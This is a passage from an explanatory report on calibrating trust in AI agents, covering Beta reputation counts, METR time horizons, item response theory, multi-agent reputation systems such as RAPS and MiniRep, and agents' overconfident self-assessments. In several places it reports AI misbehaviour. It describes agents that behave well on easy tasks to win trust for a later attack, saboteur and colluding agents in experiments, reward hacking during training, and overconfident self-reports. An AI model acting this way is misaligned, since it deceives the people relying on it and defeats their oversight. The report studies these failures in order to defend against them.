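The bound also holds only if somebody notices every failure. If the monitoring catches half of them, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 percent. The runs must also be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task are not. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, most of which the models had attempted several times. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, and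 the attempts were otherwise independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 percent. If the 300 runs were 50 tasks attempted six times each, and attempts at the same task always ended the same way, the user would have only 50 independent results, and the upper bound would be 5.8 percent. None of these bounds applies to an agent that behaves differently when it is being tested.

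### Letting old evidence fade

Agents change when developers update the model, its tools or its instructions, so an old success is weaker evidence of reliability than a recent one. To account for this, the user can multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor g, slightly below 1, before adding each new outcome. An outcome from k cases ago then has weight gᵏ, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.95 the estimate effectively rests on 20 cases, and with g = 0.99 on 100.

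Suppose an agent that has long succeeded 90 percent of the time drops to 60 percent. After 20 more cases, the expected estimate is 0.71 with g = 0.95 and 0.85 with g = 0.99. If the user had 200 earlier cases and forgot nothing, it would be 0.87. However, a shorter memory makes the estimate noisier. Even if the agent's success rate stays at 90 percent, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 with g = 0.95, compared with 0.02 with g = 0.99.

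A short memory also caps the trust that an agent can earn. If the user keeps the uniform prior at full weight and lets only the outcomes fade, the estimated trust in a flawless agent approaches 21/22, or about 0.955, when g = 0.95. The agent can therefore never pass a threshold of 0.975. Passing requires a memory of more than 38 cases, which corresponds to g above about 0.974.

Forgetting can instead depend on elapsed time. In Jlassi and colleagues' system, an idle agent's trust moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days, so 0.9 becomes 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60. Uncertainty grows while an agent is idle, but the calibrated estimate should move towards the base rate for similar agents, which need not be 0.5. If similar agents usually succeed 85 percent of the time, this rule makes idle agents look much worse than they are. It also raises the score of an idle agent that starts at 0.3.

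### Counting failures more than once

Many people feel that trust should be slow to build and quick to lose, and a simple way to get this is to count each failure w times. Over n attempts, an agent with true success rate r adds about rn to the success count and w(1 − r)n to the failure count. The estimate therefore settles at

r / (r + w(1 − r)).

With w = 3, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has an estimate of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. More data doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong number. The distortion also varies along the scale:

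| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with w = 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Weighting failures by w divides the odds by w, so the user can get the same long-run caution by leaving the estimate alone and multiplying the odds at the threshold by w. For example, a threshold of 0.75 has odds of 3. If w is 3, the odds become 9, which is a threshold of 0.9. When a check costs $5, the right threshold is 0.75 if an error costs $20 and 0.9 if it costs $50.

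Caution is better accounted for in the cost assigned to errors than in the estimate. A user who counts each failure three times is acting as if an error cost $50, without stating that figure or checking it. If another user with different costs receives the estimate, it will include caution they didn't choose, and they may add their own. The weighting also makes the estimate deliberately wrong, so nobody can test it against outcomes without first undoing the weighting.

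A failure is often more informative than a success. After 100 successes in a row, the Beta mean is 101/102 = 0.990, and three failures in a row lower it only to 0.962. But an agent with a success rate of 0.99 would fail three times in a row only about once in a million, so it is more likely that something broke. In that case, the estimate of 0.962 is far too high at a time when accuracy matters.

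This is a good objection to assuming a constant success rate, but Bayes' rule can address it without weighting. Suppose a working agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, a broken one succeeds 30 percent of the time, and last night's update had a 1 percent chance of breaking the agent. The trust probability for the first task of the day is 0.98. If the agent fails that task, the probability that it is broken rises to 0.41, and the trust probability falls to 0.70. A second failure lowers the trust probability to 0.31. These trust probabilities are calibrated if the three assumed probabilities are correct.

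A harder case for the calibrated approach is an agent, or someone controlling it, that behaves well on low-stakes tasks in order to be trusted with a high-stakes one. The success rate on the low-stakes tasks is not the relevant frequency for predicting this kind of attack. A steep penalty for failure is meant to deter the attack as well as to forecast behavior. But the user can impose the penalty directly, by withdrawing access after a failure or by limiting how much access any track record can earn, without distorting the trust estimate.

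### Borrowing from other tasks and agents

Most agents have a long record on some tasks and almost none on the one at hand. Jlassi and colleagues don't carry trust from one domain to another, so an agent with a good record in coding starts again at 0.5 on its first medical question. They do this partly for security, because it limits what a compromised agent can gain from a reputation earned elsewhere, but it also discards information that could improve the forecast.

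Suppose an agent has 18 successes and 2 failures in coding, and 1 success and 2 failures in a new kind of work. Ignoring the coding record gives Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.40. Treating all the work as one kind gives Beta(20, 5), with a mean of 0.80. A compromise is to base the prior on the coding record but give it the weight of only a few cases. For example, a Beta(4, 1) prior gives Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625. The right weight depends on how closely success in one kind of work correlates with success in the other, which the user can estimate from agents with records in both.

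Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, extends this to many agents and tasks at once. In its simplest form each agent has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the probability of success is a logistic function of the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 0.27 when it is one unit below. Each result helps estimate both the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so failing a task that most agents fail lowers an agent's estimated ability only slightly.

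In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (April 2026) adapted the model to coding agents. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and instructions. They predict a new task's difficulty from features such as its description, its tests, the state of the code and a reference solution. Some features are another language model's ratings of the task, and others come from a numerical encoding of its text.

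They tested the predictions on held-out results from four public coding benchmarks. For new tasks, the baseline predicts an agent's average success rate for every task, which is essentially the track-record estimate described above. For new agents, it predicts each task's average success rate across other agents. For a new benchmark, it predicts each language model's average success rate elsewhere. The last column shows an item-response model fitted with the held-out results included, as an upper limit. All numbers are AUROC.

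| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
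| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The model performs best on a new pairing of a language model and a scaffold when both already appear separately in its training data. It can't score a language model or scaffold that is missing from that data. It performs much worse on an unfamiliar benchmark, which is closer to the situation of a user who applies it to their own kind of work. That user also has no reference solution and usually no finished tests. When the model uses only the ratings drawn from the task description and the state of the code, its AUROC on new tasks in SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.845 to 0.797.

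These AUROC results do not test calibration, and there is reason to expect overconfidence on new tasks because the formula treats the predicted difficulty as exact when it may be well off. For example, if ability exceeds predicted difficulty by 2, the formula gives a 0.88 probability of success. If the error in predicted difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5, averaging over that error lowers the probability to about 0.81. Anyone who wants probabilities from such a model should recalibrate them on their own outcome data.

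### Time horizons as trust estimates

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, replaces fitted difficulty with something that a user can judge in advance, which is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times, and fits a logistic curve of success against task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the length at which the curve crosses one half. For a task of length t,

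ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t),

so every halving of the task's length adds β to the log-odds of success.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours and a slope of β = 0.6, both chosen only for illustration, the curve gives:

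| Time the task takes a person | 30 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 27 hours | 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

A user with a threshold of 0.75 could accept unchecked work on tasks of up to 7.6 hours. With a threshold of 0.975, the limit is 24 minutes. The second limit is also much less certain. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.6, it falls to 10 minutes, while the first falls to 5.9 hours. METR declines to publish a 99 percent horizon for related reasons. Estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate.

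The curve has another weakness for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty bend instead of keeping it straight, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Their curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight version on all 12 of their measures, which were based on proper scoring rules. The improvement came mostly from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide. But small differences matter when success rates are close to 100 percent. With h = 27 hours and β = 0.6, the straight version predicts that cutting a task from 30 minutes to 2 would reduce the failure rate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, but most of that reduction would not occur if the two tasks are about equally difficult.

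A probability read from the curve is also an average over tasks of similar length, and the agent may do much better on some than on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A trust probability of 0.5 could be calibrated for the whole group but a poor guide to most of the tasks in it. Once the agent has attempted a particular task a few times, those results are better evidence than the task's length.

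The human times on the horizontal axis can also mislead. METR's testers come to each task without background, like a new hire, so a job that takes an experienced employee one hour may count as several. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual testers, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 24-minute limit could then be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes. Doubling times change by less than 10 percent in the same analysis, which makes the trend more dependable than any one model's horizon, but a trust probability depends on the horizon.

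Finally, METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models did much worse when METR tried tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed those estimates from scores on another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but their direction agrees with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier work. A user whose tasks differ from METR's should treat the horizon as a weak prior and quickly replace it with evidence from local outcomes.

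### What a new version should inherit

When a developer replaces a model, the old record is still partly valid. One way to use it is to multiply the old counts by a discount before adding them to the prior. Suppose the old version had 180 successes and 20 failures. With a discount of 0.1, the new version starts with the equivalent of 18 successes and 2 failures, which gives Beta(19, 3) again on a uniform prior. If it then fails 5 of its first 10 tasks, its trust probability falls from 0.86 to 0.75. After the same 10 tasks, counting the old record in full would give 0.88, and ignoring it would give 0.50.

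Discounting widens the distribution but hardly moves its centre, even though new versions are usually better at completing tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. With β = 0.6, that improvement would raise a task's probability of success from 0.80 to 0.90. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model, and the 95 percent interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Across that interval, the same task's probability could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.97. The user has good reason to expect an improvement but little idea of its size until the new version has done some work.

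AISI found no clear trend between rule-breaking and capability, so a more capable agent doesn't warrant a higher trust estimate for following rules. A predecessor's clean record should count for less after an upgrade.

It also helps to know which part of the agent changed. In Ge and colleagues' model, a user who replaces only the scaffold can keep the language model's ability estimate and estimate the new scaffold's ability from its results with other language models. They tested this on 30 held-out pairings of a language model and a scaffold. Before the new agent had attempted any tasks, its predicted ability was about as accurate as an estimate from 10 randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer made much difference.

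They base the strength of that starting estimate on the size of their past prediction errors. In principle, a user could choose the discount for a new language model in the same way, by checking how well each old version's record predicted its successor's. But a user who has been through five upgrades has only five comparisons, some from a time when models were improving at a different rate. For rare failures, both versions in a comparison may have no recorded failures.

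## Combining reports from other agents

A user with little experience of an agent may know others who have worked with it, and their reports can supply the missing track record. In multi-agent systems, the user is often another agent deciding whose work to build on. The user, human or agent, has to decide how much weight to give these second-hand reports.

The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002 for electronic commerce, adds the successes and failures in a report to the Beta counts from the user's own experience. Suppose the user has seen an agent succeed once and fail once, which gives a trust probability of 0.50 with a uniform prior. A reporter has seen the same agent succeed in 18 of 20 tasks. Adding the reporter's counts gives Beta(20, 4), which has a mean of 0.83.

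That sum is right only if the reporter is honest, judges success by the user's standard, saw the agent do similar work, and isn't describing cases the user has already counted. A user who doubts any of this can multiply the reported counts by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.2, the report adds 3.6 successes and 0.4 failures, and the mean is 0.70. A user who has kept old reports and knows how the agents later behaved can choose the weight that would have given the best Brier score.

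### Subjective logic

Jøsang's subjective logic, which dates from the late 1990s, separates a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. An opinion about whether an agent will succeed has four parts. Belief, b, is the weight of evidence that it will. Disbelief, d, is the weight of evidence that it won't. Uncertainty, u, is the weight left unassigned for lack of evidence. These three add up to 1. The base rate, a, is the probability the user would state with no evidence. The opinion corresponds to the probability b + a × u.

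This is the Beta distribution in another notation. With a prior worth two cases, r successes and s failures give b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). A record of 18 successes in 20 cases gives (b, d, u) = (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). With a base rate of 0.5, the resulting probability is 0.86, the same as the Beta mean.

The notation is handy for discounting a report. Suppose the user's belief in the reporter is 0.8 and the report is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which corresponds to seven successes and one failure. At face value, with a base rate of 0.5, the report gives 0.80. To discount it, the user multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by 0.8 and moves the rest to uncertainty:

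b = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
d = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
u = 1 − 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.36

The probability is now 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.74.

We get the same number if we assume the reporter is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise reports at random, because 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74. So the discounted estimate is calibrated if four in five such reports are sound and the rest carry no information. If the rest were lies that swapped successes and failures, the right figure would be 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68. The base rate matters more after discounting. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the face-value estimate by 0.08 and the discounted one by 0.14.

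Discounting this way limits how much evidence one report can carry. When belief in the reporter is 0.8, the discounted report's uncertainty can't fall below 0.2, the uncertainty of a record of eight cases. A report based on 800 tasks therefore counts for slightly less than eight cases the user saw in person. This limit makes sense if the user suspects a lie, since a liar can invent 800 cases as easily as eight. If the user suspects only occasional labelling mistakes, the limit discards most of the evidence, and it works better to correct for the reporter's error rates, as for any imperfect judge.

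### EigenTrust and shares of standing

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, scores peers in file-sharing networks. Each peer rates every other peer by the number of satisfactory downloads it has had from that peer minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative ratings to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The algorithm then repeatedly recomputes each peer's score from the ratings that peer receives, weighting each rating by the rater's own score, until the scores settle.

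The final scores add up to 1 over the whole network, so they are shares of standing and not probabilities of good behaviour. Four equally good agents get 0.25 each and ten get 0.10 each, whether they succeed 99 percent of the time or 60 percent. Suppose that everyone rates four unequal agents from the same ten tasks each:

| Successes in 10 tasks | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory minus unsatisfactory | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
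| EigenTrust score | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Beta mean, uniform prior | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

If an agent's score is its successes minus its failures, an agent that succeeds half the time scores zero. Agents with different success rates can also have the same score. For example, 10 successes in 10 attempts and 100 in 190 both give a score of 10. A user could fit a map from scores to success rates in a fixed network, but the map would fail as soon as agents joined or left.

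### Reputation among language-model agents

In 2026 several groups gave language-model agents reputations of this kind. They mainly report task accuracy, agreement rates and agent rankings, none of which establishes calibration. For example, halving every weight in a trust-weighted vote doesn't change the winner, so a vote can pick the right answer even when its weights are miscalibrated.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the beta reputation system. Its software, RAPS, sends each message to the agents whose stated roles match the message's content. Each agent runs a watchdog, a language model that marks every message the agent receives as sound or not. The agent keeps three Beta ratings of each peer: one from the watchdog's verdicts, one for the peer's credibility as a reporter, and an overall rating that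 adds other agents' reports at a reduced weight.

They tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after adding agents with instructions to mislead the others. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Truthful and adversarial agents | 5 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reputation | 88.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Without reputation | 86.9 | 83.7 | 69.3 | 33.3 | 53.6 |

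The reputation layer clearly helps, but removing it removes both the reports and the watchdogs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reports contribute.

Li and colleagues call the mean of each rating "calibrated", but their update rule gives a reason to doubt this, because it discounts the uniform prior along with the evidence. As a result, forgetting old evidence makes the estimate less cautious, when it should make it more cautious. After 100 sound messages from an agent, its estimated failure probability would be 0.03 percent with a forgetting factor of 0.95, compared with 1 percent with no forgetting. With the same forgetting factor but the prior kept at full strength, it would be 4.6 percent.

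*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method in which language models count events and code does the arithmetic. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, every agent read the public transcript and reported how many positive and negative things each counterpart had done, such as making a compromise or reversing an endorsement without explanation. Code added these counts to the discounted earlier counts and took the mean of the resulting Beta distribution. In other runs, the model scored its counterparts itself, using either a fixed rubric or its own criteria.

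In the main setting, agents using the Beta method gave the saboteur the lowest trust in 89.5 to 95.4 percent of assessments. The model's own criteria did better than the Beta method with Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 98 percent) but worse with Grok 4.1 Fast (75 to 89 percent). The rubric did worse with Gemini and better with Grok. These figures measure discrimination, not calibration. Under the Beta method, the saboteur's trust stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to its starting value of 0.5, while the honest agents' trust rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur ranked lowest, but anyone who read 0.45 as the chance that it would negotiate in good faith would have been badly wrong.

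The scores did carry information. Sarker and colleagues ran controls in which agents got instructions on using trust, but every score was fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random. Agents with real scores reached agreement more often in 23 of 24 comparisons with these controls, though not every difference was statistically significant. Scores without instructions did not significantly change the agreement rate. Scores with instructions raised it by up to 23 percentage points for Grok (from 45.5 to 68.5 percent), but by much less for Gemini, whose agents often disregarded their trust scores when voting.

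### Training a model to find the reliable peer

A developer can train the model to judge its peers instead of computing trust outside the model. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, began by showing that ordinary training doesn't teach this. They gave two small models five past questions with answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, then a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the models scored 84 to 87 percent. The scores hardly changed when the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on the new question, so the models had learned almost nothing from the history. When both peers were wrong, the scores fell to between 20 and 49 percent.

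The method splits the work into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and picks the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it receives that conclusion, the new question and the peers' current answers, and gives its answer. Training rewards the second stage for a correct answer and the first with a "peer recognition reward" of 1 if the model picks the reliable peer and 0 otherwise.

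Separating the two training stages matters for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues added the recognition reward to single-stage training, one model's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 62.2 percent on mathematics and from 75.7 to 55.4 percent on coding. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the model ignored the history and guessed which peer was reliable from the current answers. With the same reward in two-stage training, the model reached 81.1 percent on mathematics and 89.2 percent on coding.

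In the harder tests, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers, so naming a peer at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named the reliable peer, both when it saw only the peers' answers to the new question and when it also saw their reasoning. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and GPQA has difficult science questions. Only the two Qwen models had been through the training.

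| Model | MMLU-Pro, answers | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GPQA, answers | GPQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7 | 98.9 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7 | 82.2 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

The history contains no answer key, so a model has to work out who was right. That probably explains why the small models did so much worse on GPQA. The GPQA test also had only 40 questions, so a measured rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26 percent, which is barely above chance, to 55 percent.

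Using the history usually improved the final answers when three peers were deceptive. With answers only, Qwen 3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.0 to 82.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 90 to 100 percent on GPQA. With four ordinary peers of varying strength, the gains were smaller, and some models did worse.

A wrong answer from a trusted peer can sharply reduce an agent's accuracy. When the historically reliable peer was wrong and an unreliable one was right, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5 to 35.0 percent on GPQA, far below the 90.0 percent it scores with no peers. GPT-5-mini fell less, from 85.0 to 75.0 percent.

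None of this produces a trust probability. The model names a peer, and its reward doesn't depend on how confident it is in that choice. One of the four peers is also always reliable enough to follow, so the model never has to reject them all.

### The same evidence counted twice

Adding up reports assumes that they describe different observations. Suppose three peers each report that an agent succeeded in ten tasks out of ten. If these were thirty separate tasks, a uniform prior gives Beta(31, 1) and a trust probability of 0.969. If all three peers are repeating the same ten observations, the correct posterior is Beta(11, 1), with a trust probability of 0.917. When a check costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold for accepting work unchecked is 0.95. A user who added up the repeated reports would therefore accept the work, expecting to lose an average of $3.13 per task, when the expected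 loss is $8.33.

The best remedy is for reporters to pass on individual outcomes with task identifiers, so that the user can count each outcome once. From summaries alone, the user can tell only that the evidence covers between ten and thirty distinct cases.

RAPS avoids one form of the problem because witnesses pass on only their first-hand ratings, so rumours can't circulate. But in Li and colleagues' update, an agent can ask for reports whenever a message arrives, and it adds the witness's whole rating each time. If a witness has ten observations (12 counts with the prior) and a weight of 0.2, every new message adds 1 count of direct evidence and 2.4 counts of hearsay, even if the witness has seen nothing new. An agent should add only what has changed since the last report.

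Separate observations can still share an error. If three reporters use the same faulty judge, more reports only make the user more confident in the wrong number. Models judging the same patch can also agree on a false verdict. By a standard approximation, n equally informative reports whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports, so three reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones.

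*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) includes a limit of this kind. In its system, several agents debate the same question, and a weighted vote usually settles the result. Agents that run on the same underlying model form a group, and the total weight of a group of m agents can't exceed its heaviest member's weight times [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)]. Three agents with equal weights therefore count as at most 1.11 agents, which amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.85 between them. The 0.15 is a fixed setting rather than an estimate from data, but the actual correlation will vary with the task.

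### False reports, collusion and new names

Reporters may also lie. RAPS compares each report with the agent's current overall rating and flags the reporter if the two means differ by too many standard deviations. (As printed, one of its rules then admits the reporters who have most often failed this test, presumably because of a reversed sign.) The test works poorly for users with no experience, who need reports most. They start with a uniform distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so no report's mean can be more than 1.73 standard deviations away. A cut-off of 2 would therefore let every false report through. For an experienced user, even an honest warning that a reliable agent has just broken fails the test.

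Colluders can also move the estimate in small steps. Suppose the user has seen an agent succeed in 2 of 5 tasks, which gives a trust probability of 0.43. Ten invented witnesses each claim five successes and one failure, and then ten more each claim eight successes. At a weight of 0.2, all twenty reports pass the test, and the estimate rises to 0.65 and then 0.77. Capping the combined weight of all reports, regardless of the number of witnesses, would stop this.

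EigenTrust has a similar weakness if it reserves part of the standing, say 15 percent, to share equally among all members. Suppose 90 of 100 identities are fake and rate only one another, and the ten honest agents also rate only one another. The fake identities then end up with 90 percent of the standing. The usual defence is to give the reserved share only to agents already known to be good.

An attack is harder to stop when the malicious agents have earned their reputations. Three such agents with long, honest records can outvote seven others on the one question that matters. MiniRep therefore checks the current answers before applying reputations. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, a second model checks for signs of manipulation, and suspicious answers lose most of their weight. Zhang and colleagues trained the first model with a penalty for calibration error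 and then recalibrated its output, so its estimates are at least meant to be calibrated probabilities, while the agents' reputations had no such training.

The test of MiniRep used ten agents, three of them malicious. On competition mathematics, MiniRep scored 61.95 percent under attack, compared with 54.37 percent for beta reputation, the best alternative. On programming it was almost level with EigenTrust (78.15 against 77.92 percent). Against agents that first built a reputation and then attacked, it beat every alternative in five of eight programming conditions, by one to three points on 100 tasks. Unlike the other reputation systems, MiniRep checked the current answers and adjusted for them before voting, so its gains may come from that check and not from better reputations. The models that did the checking had also trained on five of the seven types of attack in the test.

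MiniRep assumes that agents keep their identities and that the system can identify the model each one runs on. Zhang and colleagues expect agent registries to supply this information, but note that the feedback in existing registries is rarely based on verifiable interactions.

If agents can easily take new names, one with a ruined reputation can return as a newcomer, so users can't keep their trust in it below the level they give newcomers for long. The calibrated starting estimate is then the average success rate across all new names, including those taken by returning offenders. If 70 percent of new names belong to honest newcomers who succeed 85 percent of the time, and 30 percent belong to offenders who succeed 20 percent of the time, the estimate is 65.5 percent. Users will therefore trust honest newcomers much less than they deserve until the newcomers build their own records or new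 names become harder to get.

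## Estimating the chance of success on a single task

A track record gives an agent's success rate over a group of tasks, and other agents' reports can refine it. To predict which of those tasks the agent will fail, a forecaster needs evidence about the particular task or attempt. This evidence is easiest to get from the agent itself.

### Asking the agent

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to estimate the probability of success before, during and after the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. They tested three models from the end of 2025. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 percent and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent.

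A second agent running on the same model made each estimate. Before the work, it could read the project's files but not change or run anything. During the work, it looked at the partial attempt after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. In a second version of the review, its instructions were to look for bugs first.

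| Model | Time of estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After, looking for bugs | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After, looking for bugs | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
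| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After, looking for bugs | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The estimates were much too high in every row. After reviewing its finished patches, GPT-5.2-Codex gave them an average 73 percent chance of success, but only 35 percent worked. Always forecasting each model's own success rate would have produced Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, all better than any in the table. A user would therefore have made better forecasts from the track record alone than by believing the agents.

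For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished patch, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95 percent interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If the difference is real, it may be because a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The estimate beforehand was 45 percent, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without looking it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82 percent, but the patch failed.

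Estimates made during a task fell as the work went on, from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was about the same in successful and failed attempts. The lower estimates reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's signed gap from +0.32 to +0.12, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and the last check.

Looking for bugs gave the lowest ECE of the three methods for every model, but it cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it seems to have made the reviewer more pessimistic rather than more discerning, because the estimates fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and by 0.12 on patches that failed. Kaddour and colleagues then recalibrated the ordinary review's estimates with a simple formula (Platt scaling, explained below), which reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs.

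For the other two models, the estimates fell more on patches that failed than on patches that succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 0.18 on failures and 0.05 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.16 and 0.08. Neither difference is statistically significant, but some individual cases are persuasive. In one, a patch that failed had added a field to a library catalogue's search by changing a single line. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the field from the results, and gave it 25 percent.

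Asking several models gives little protection, because they tend to make the same mistake. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13 percent of those. When they reviewed patches for bugs, they agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence, since GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively.

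### Newer models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), the Princeton group whose reliability measures were discussed earlier, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each model five times on each task and asked it to rate its confidence after finishing. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline.

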